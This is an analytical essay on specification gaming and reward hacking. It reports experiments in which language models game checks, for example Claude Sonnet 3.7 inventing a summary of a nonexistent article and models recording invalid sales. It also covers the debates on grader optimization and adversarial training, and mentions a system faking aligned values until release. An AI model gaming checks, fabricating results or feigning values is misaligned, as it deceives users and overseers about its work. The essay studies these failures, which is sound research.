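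Other solutions are unintended but not extreme, and a person with the same incentives might choose them too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over. Dharna and colleagues report that programs playing the strategy game *StarCraft II* earned rewards for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that repair themselves. The programs let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight.

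Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, leaving the weaker one closer to the intended result. Yudkowsky concedes the same point to the objector in another form. This implies that mild results from weak optimizers don't show that stronger ones will produce mild results.

More recent evidence comes from language models acting as office assistants and programmers. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty. The models had information showing that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In a published example,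 Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, models could reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale.

All the leading models they tested gamed the objective at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. To find out whether training contributes, they compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained version gamed the objective more often, by 32% to 170%. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed the objective more often at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the rate.

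These outcomes were all unintended, but none was strange. An invented summary or a false sales record is a familiar kind of cheating. The tests could hardly have produced anything stranger, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that even weak models could carry out, and in most settings the model could do little besides cheat or not cheat. The results are good evidence that optimizers exploit errors in their objectives, but they provide little evidence about how extreme the exploitation becomes when the model has more options.

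Also, Dharna and colleagues gathered stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often optimization goes wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of laboratory evidence, concludes from two other studies that models can game their objectives, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

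But similar failures also appear outside tests designed to provoke them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by evolutionary search. When the scoring program checked a condition only at separate points instead of everywhere, the search sometimes returned false solutions that met the condition at those points but violated it between them. The researchers had to design stricter checks to rule these out.

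Local peaks don't necessarily protect against this either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Models often got a high visible reward while failing on the hidden score. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a high-reward strategy before they had ever tried the safe one. The search stopped at a nearby local peak, as the more careful version of the objection predicts, but that peak was an unsafe strategy.

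## Would an agent search for inputs that exploit its own standards?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a program deliberately pushed a learned score upward. Using these experiments to predict how advanced AI will behave requires assuming that the AI will do the same to whatever it has learned about human values. Two disputes that began in 2022 depend on this assumption, one about artificial pictures of faces and the other about agents that judge their own plans.

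### Faces and missing noses

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If people wrote down everything they care about but forgot boredom, he thinks, a machine that optimized the list might repeat one excellent moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence, objects that trained systems don't make this kind of mistake. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and an adult who lists human values from memory may leave out boredom. But machine-learning systems learn from examples, and almost none of the faces on a website of artificial portraits have anything obviously wrong with them. (She did once see one made of neon green goo.)

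Grace argues that the values a system learns don't have to exactly match the values its developers try to teach it. People's values differ too, one person might arrive at different values after different periods of reflection, and society uses incentives to keep many people with bad values fairly harmless. She then argues that the difference between the learned and intended values may be small enough. More data reduces it, people probably learn many of their own values from examples as well, and the things she has seen AI learn so far look close to the originals. If a system learned her values as well as current ones learn faces, it might carry them out better than she does. She also finds it hard to describe values that are close enough to human values to come out of training and yet disastrous.

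She allows one large exception. A system that understood its situation could pretend to have the intended values until its developers released it, and in that case its real values could be almost anything.

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained, when asked, that AI systems can work out what a face is, but the most face-like thing they could produce would not look very human.

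The faces on the website came from a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and its discriminator, a kind of classifier, scores how much an image looks like a real photograph. Developers train the two against each other, then use only the generator to make pictures. "Maximally face-like" could therefore mean either the generator's most probable image or the image the discriminator scores highest.

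One of Soares's critics chose the generator, StyleGAN2, a well-known model that generates faces. Its input is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros, and from that list it produces an ordinary face. This is mildly impressive because the all-zero list is an unusual input. If the list has 512 numbers, a typical random list is about √512, or 23, standard deviations away from it. But nobody in this test was trying to raise a score. Also, the most probable example of something usually isn't the best one. Another participant pointed out that the most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated, if you correct for length.

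Soares's challenge makes more sense for the discriminator, whose job is to rate images. A system that acts on learned values would similarly use them to rate possible outcomes and look for one with a high rating. Nobody in the discussion had generated the image the discriminator would rate highest, but Ege Erdil, who debated Grace's argument with Ronny Fernandez in a recorded conversation, was fairly sure that it wouldn't look like a face. Activation maximization supports him, since it usually produces noise when unconstrained. Erdil also mentioned a known problem in GAN training. If developers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator eventually finds a defect and produces images that are obviously wrong to people. He recalled a talk about a similar failure in protein design, where holding a trained classifier fixed and searching for the protein with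 the best predicted properties produced garbage.

The critics answered that nobody generates faces by maximizing the discriminator. Developers draw samples from the generator, and more computing power makes those samples more realistic, not more extreme. Erdil replied that people avoid maximizing the discriminator because they know it fails, which was his point. Both claims are true. A developer who wants pictures of faces can avoid the failure by sampling, so the question is whether a developer who wants good plans can do the same.

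### Sampling plans instead of maximizing them

One critic thought so, and proposed building planners in the same way as image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic image remains. A diffusion planner would generate realistic sequences of actions and events, and a second model, which rates outcomes, would steer it towards good ones. Roughly, the planner would draw each plan with a probability proportional to

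P(plan) × P(good | plan)<sup>w</sup>

where P(plan) is the generator's probability of producing the plan, P(good | plan) is the rating, and w is the strength of the steering. With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the planner returns typical good plans.

Suppose that ordinary plans have a rating of 0.5, while a strange plan that fools the rating model has a rating of 0.99 and a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>. At w = 1, the planner picks the strange plan about twice in a trillion draws. It picks that plan 42% of the time at w = 40 and almost always at w = 60. The critic acknowledged that stronger steering in diffusion planners gives plans with higher ratings that are less realistic. As with a quantilizer, the protection comes from staying close to the plans the generator is likely to produce.

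The critic thinks that an unrealistic plan would simply fail, and that the danger would come from a rating model too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. An image generator with the same weakness might respond to a request for a happy person with a realistic picture of a corpse. Developers could guard against this by improving the rating model along with the generator and by testing the system in a simulation.

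Erdil objected that a planner trained only to imitate people could be faster than they are, but would repeat their mistakes and couldn't find plans they would never think of. The critic suggested also training the generator on plans made inside a learned world model. That would remove the limit, but it could also make the generator more likely to produce strange plans, so reaching them would take less steering.

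Erdil also stressed how much harm a mistake can do. A face generator can produce one monstrous picture in a million without hurting anyone, and its developers can correct the fault when they see it. If a single bad decision could be catastrophic, good average performance isn't enough. People are also nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face, but not of whether a plan is good. Fernandez, who had liked the comparison with faces, agreed that this was an important difference. He suggested giving high scores only to outcomes that human judges confidently consider good. Erdil answered that a system could propose outcomes that the judges would confidently but wrongly consider good.

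Their conversation also exposed a problem with d, which measures the difference between two sets of values by a single number. Erdil objected that any two sets that differ in an important way will disagree strongly about some possible world. Fernandez proposed defining d as how much worse the world would be, by your own standards, if the other values were maximized instead of yours. Erdil expected this to be large even between the two of them.

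The artificial portraits provide evidence about typical error, which is very different from d. A learned score that is wrong about one option in a trillion has almost no average error, but if that option has the highest score, d can still be enormous by Fernandez's definition. This partly answers Grace's request for a small difference that would be disastrous, since image classifiers have errors of this kind and searches find them. But we still lack a description of the corresponding error in a system's values. Grace's comparison with people also raises an awkward question for Fernandez's definition. If ordinary differences between people are catastrophic by that measure, then, as she points out, the problem extends beyond AI.

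Grace has shown that leaving out something as basic as a nose is a poor model of how trained systems go wrong. Soares and Erdil make a strong case that learning a category well enough to produce typical examples doesn't make the learned score safe to maximize. Fort and Whitaker's 2025 pictures of volcanoes complicate Soares's challenge, because they were made by increasing a score and still looked natural. But that search worked because people had designed it around what they knew about natural images.

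### The mother and her two children

The dispute about plans began in 2022, when Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued that a common design for agents invites this kind of failure. In that design, an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the agent's main or only aim is to find the plan with the highest rating. Turner calls this grader optimization. The grader could be a person, a simulation of a person, or a formula that the agent applies internally, so the agent doesn't have to tamper with a physical device to get a false rating.

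Turner illustrates the idea with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. In the other, "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and evaluation-child's model of her gives slightly inflated ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. He starts spending more time there and less on his work. Once he is much cleverer, he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head to a particular angle makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, because it involves neither hard work nor good behaviour.

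Without the story, the argument is as follows.

1. The agent's main or only aim is a high rating.
2. People can't build a grader that rates every possible plan correctly.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some plans will get extremely high ratings by mistake.
4. A capable agent that searches widely will find one of these plans and choose it.

In this argument, a larger option space is a danger because it contains more overrated plans for the agent to find. Turner relies on the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of three plans is overrated by about 0.85 on average, the top-rated of a thousand by 3.2, and the top-rated of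 a million by 4.9.

With errors like these, the curse grows slowly, and a wider search does no harm. The argument holds only if some errors are rare and enormous, such as the rating of ten million, or if the search moves towards errors instead of finding them by chance. The experiments on images and prompts show that a search can do this when the grader is a neural network. The robot planners that discarded good plans for failing ones with better scores were also small-scale grader optimizers.

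Turner also argues that grader optimization fails for simple goals, such as making diamonds or playing tic-tac-toe, as well as for complicated ones. He takes this as a sign that the problem is the design, not the choice of goal. But it is easy to write a perfect grader for positions on a tic-tac-toe board, so his claim is plausible only if the grader has to judge everything the agent might do in the outside world.

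### Does holding the value directly help?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, fixed graders that can't mark a plan down for seeming suspicious. A grader might instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average, so losing a few patterns would hardly matter.

Byrnes also argued that giving the agent the value directly only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an agent that values diamonds as the agent understands them. If its understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole, but the agent will have found an excellent way of making what it calls diamonds, and it is the agent's judgment that decides which plans count as tricks. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He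 explained that he didn't object to an agent that uses a grader, only to a grader optimizer, whose main or only aim is the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, accepted that searching hard for a high rating is dangerous if the rating is flawed. But he asked how the mother was supposed to produce value-child. She might get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, an agent in training might make a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and its developers might reward it because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The agent could then learn to value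 the pictures. Or it could learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and one day fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent would work as hard as it could towards the wrong thing, without trying to fool anyone.

Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. He thinks of a value as something that influences decisions in certain situations, not as a quantity that the agent maximizes. People can love their mothers without a flawless definition of love, and an agent that lost one of its many habits of favouring diamonds would probably still make them. The agent would also have a reason to guard against its own errors, because a plan that merely triggers its diamond-recognizing machinery wouldn't produce the diamonds it wants. A grader optimizer, by contrast, has every reason to look for such a plan.

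Shah was less worried about a good value with a piece missing than about a value aimed at the wrong thing from the start, because the wrong value would direct all of the agent's planning. He also thought an imperfect grader could be safe as long as the agent couldn't exploit its mistakes. He described an agent that holds its value directly but would still test the limits of that value. It runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a more efficient process that leaves some impurities. Even a 0.001% improvement matters a lot at that scale, so the agent has to work out how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Turner would say this agent wants to get the answer right. But it can check a doubtful plan only against its other beliefs and values, so it won't notice a mistake they all share.

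Shah thought that most AI systems of the near and medium term would hold goals directly, even if developers used graders to train them, and Turner agreed that training with graders produces such agents. They disagreed about how much safety this provides. Turner has shown that the two designs give an agent different reasons to look for errors in its own standards, but not that developers can instil values accurately enough for the difference to protect people.

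Later tests of language models don't settle the question, because different motives can produce the same result. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a nonexistent article, it may have been aiming at the checking program's approval, like evaluation-child, or it may have learned to value work that looks finished, as almost-value-child might.

### Can an agent avoid searching too widely?

Turner also defends value-child by arguing that sensible agents don't search through all possible plans. He says he usually considers at most three, and that habits and quick judgments determine which ones come to mind. An agent that could model its own thinking would foresee that a search through every plan would turn up one that fools it, so it would avoid such a search.

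Shah replied that whether a short list is safe depends on how the agent came up with it. The same is true of the walker in the fog. An agent that considers only a few complete plans could still reach a strange one if each step in building a plan favours whatever raises the rating.

Another participant pointed out that people, who presumably hold values in the way Turner describes, still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An advanced AI system might do as much thinking as a whole society, and so have at least as many chances to go wrong. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had shaped the ideas to win followers, but he said the examples had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

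The same participant worried that an agent that maximizes would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer has to spend effort defending itself against harmful plans that its own search finds. Neither offered measurements. In the planning experiments, more search sometimes helped and sometimes turned successes into failures, so it isn't safe to assume that maximizing gives an agent a competitive advantage or a disadvantage.

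### Training against an opponent who can do anything

If an agent does search for errors in a learned standard, developers could try to remove the errors first. In 2024, the essayist Zack Davis asked whether adversarial training could do this. He worried that a function could judge natural inputs correctly almost every time and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. One of his examples was the network that learned to tell two concentric spheres apart but got most of its boundary wrong.

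Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, doubted that adversarial training could protect an agent's standards against inputs that exploit them. The training requires a definition of the attacks to defend against, and nobody can set a realistic limit on what a superintelligence might try as it optimizes the universe. It also requires correct answers, so people would have to judge each new kind of future, and current methods need many examples. Some inputs may fool people too, in which case the training would copy their mistakes.

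Dai also suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network pay less attention to particular features. He would rather work out what correct reasoning about values is and use that to correct both machines and people, but he gave no method for doing this.

Other participants were more optimistic that scale would help, because very large vision networks rely on an object's shape almost as much as people do. The response was that this improvement came many years after researchers first noticed adversarial examples. If the first extremely powerful systems learn slightly wrong values, a solution ten years later may be too late.

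One participant questioned whether the right answers always form a pattern that a network could learn robustly. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes turn a profit into a loss, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be jagged however closely one looks. This rarely matters for ordinary plans, but it matters for a plan that a search has picked for its high score. Someone replied that a plan's profitability is still a definite fact that a model could in principle learn, and that the problem is with current methods, which can be accurate on normal plans and wrong on artificial ones.

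For a limited optimizer, a jagged boundary could help or hurt. If the search tests each plan in the real world, it may stop at a low local peak. If it uses a learned model instead, the model may have smoothed away the jagged parts, so the search can easily climb to a plan that the model scores incorrectly.

### Where the upward push would come from

Grace gives some reasons to doubt that advanced systems will search this hard. Perfect maximization would take more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real agent falls short of it, some perhaps very far short. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that together keep a house tidy. Since no part of the machine searches for the best route to a tidy house, she wouldn't expect it to find a strange one. If strong maximizers tend to cause trouble for their users,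 customers will also have a reason to choose milder systems. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

There are also economic reasons to expect a strong search. Users will want results that nobody has achieved before, and a system made of fixed rules is unlikely to produce them. One of Turner's critics argued that if planning is effective and people can't persuade everyone to give it up, someone has to find out how to make it safe.

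Pressure to exploit a standard can also come from outside the agent, because training with rewards is itself a search for an agent that scores well. Erdil warned that training on human feedback selects for looking good to people. Such training could therefore produce an agent that exploits its judges' mistakes out of habit, without comparing plans. Turner set training aside because his argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions, while Shah thought a fair comparison of the two designs had to include it. The experiments show what can happen when a process pushes a learned score upward, but the people in these disputes disagree about whether advanced agents will contain such a process.
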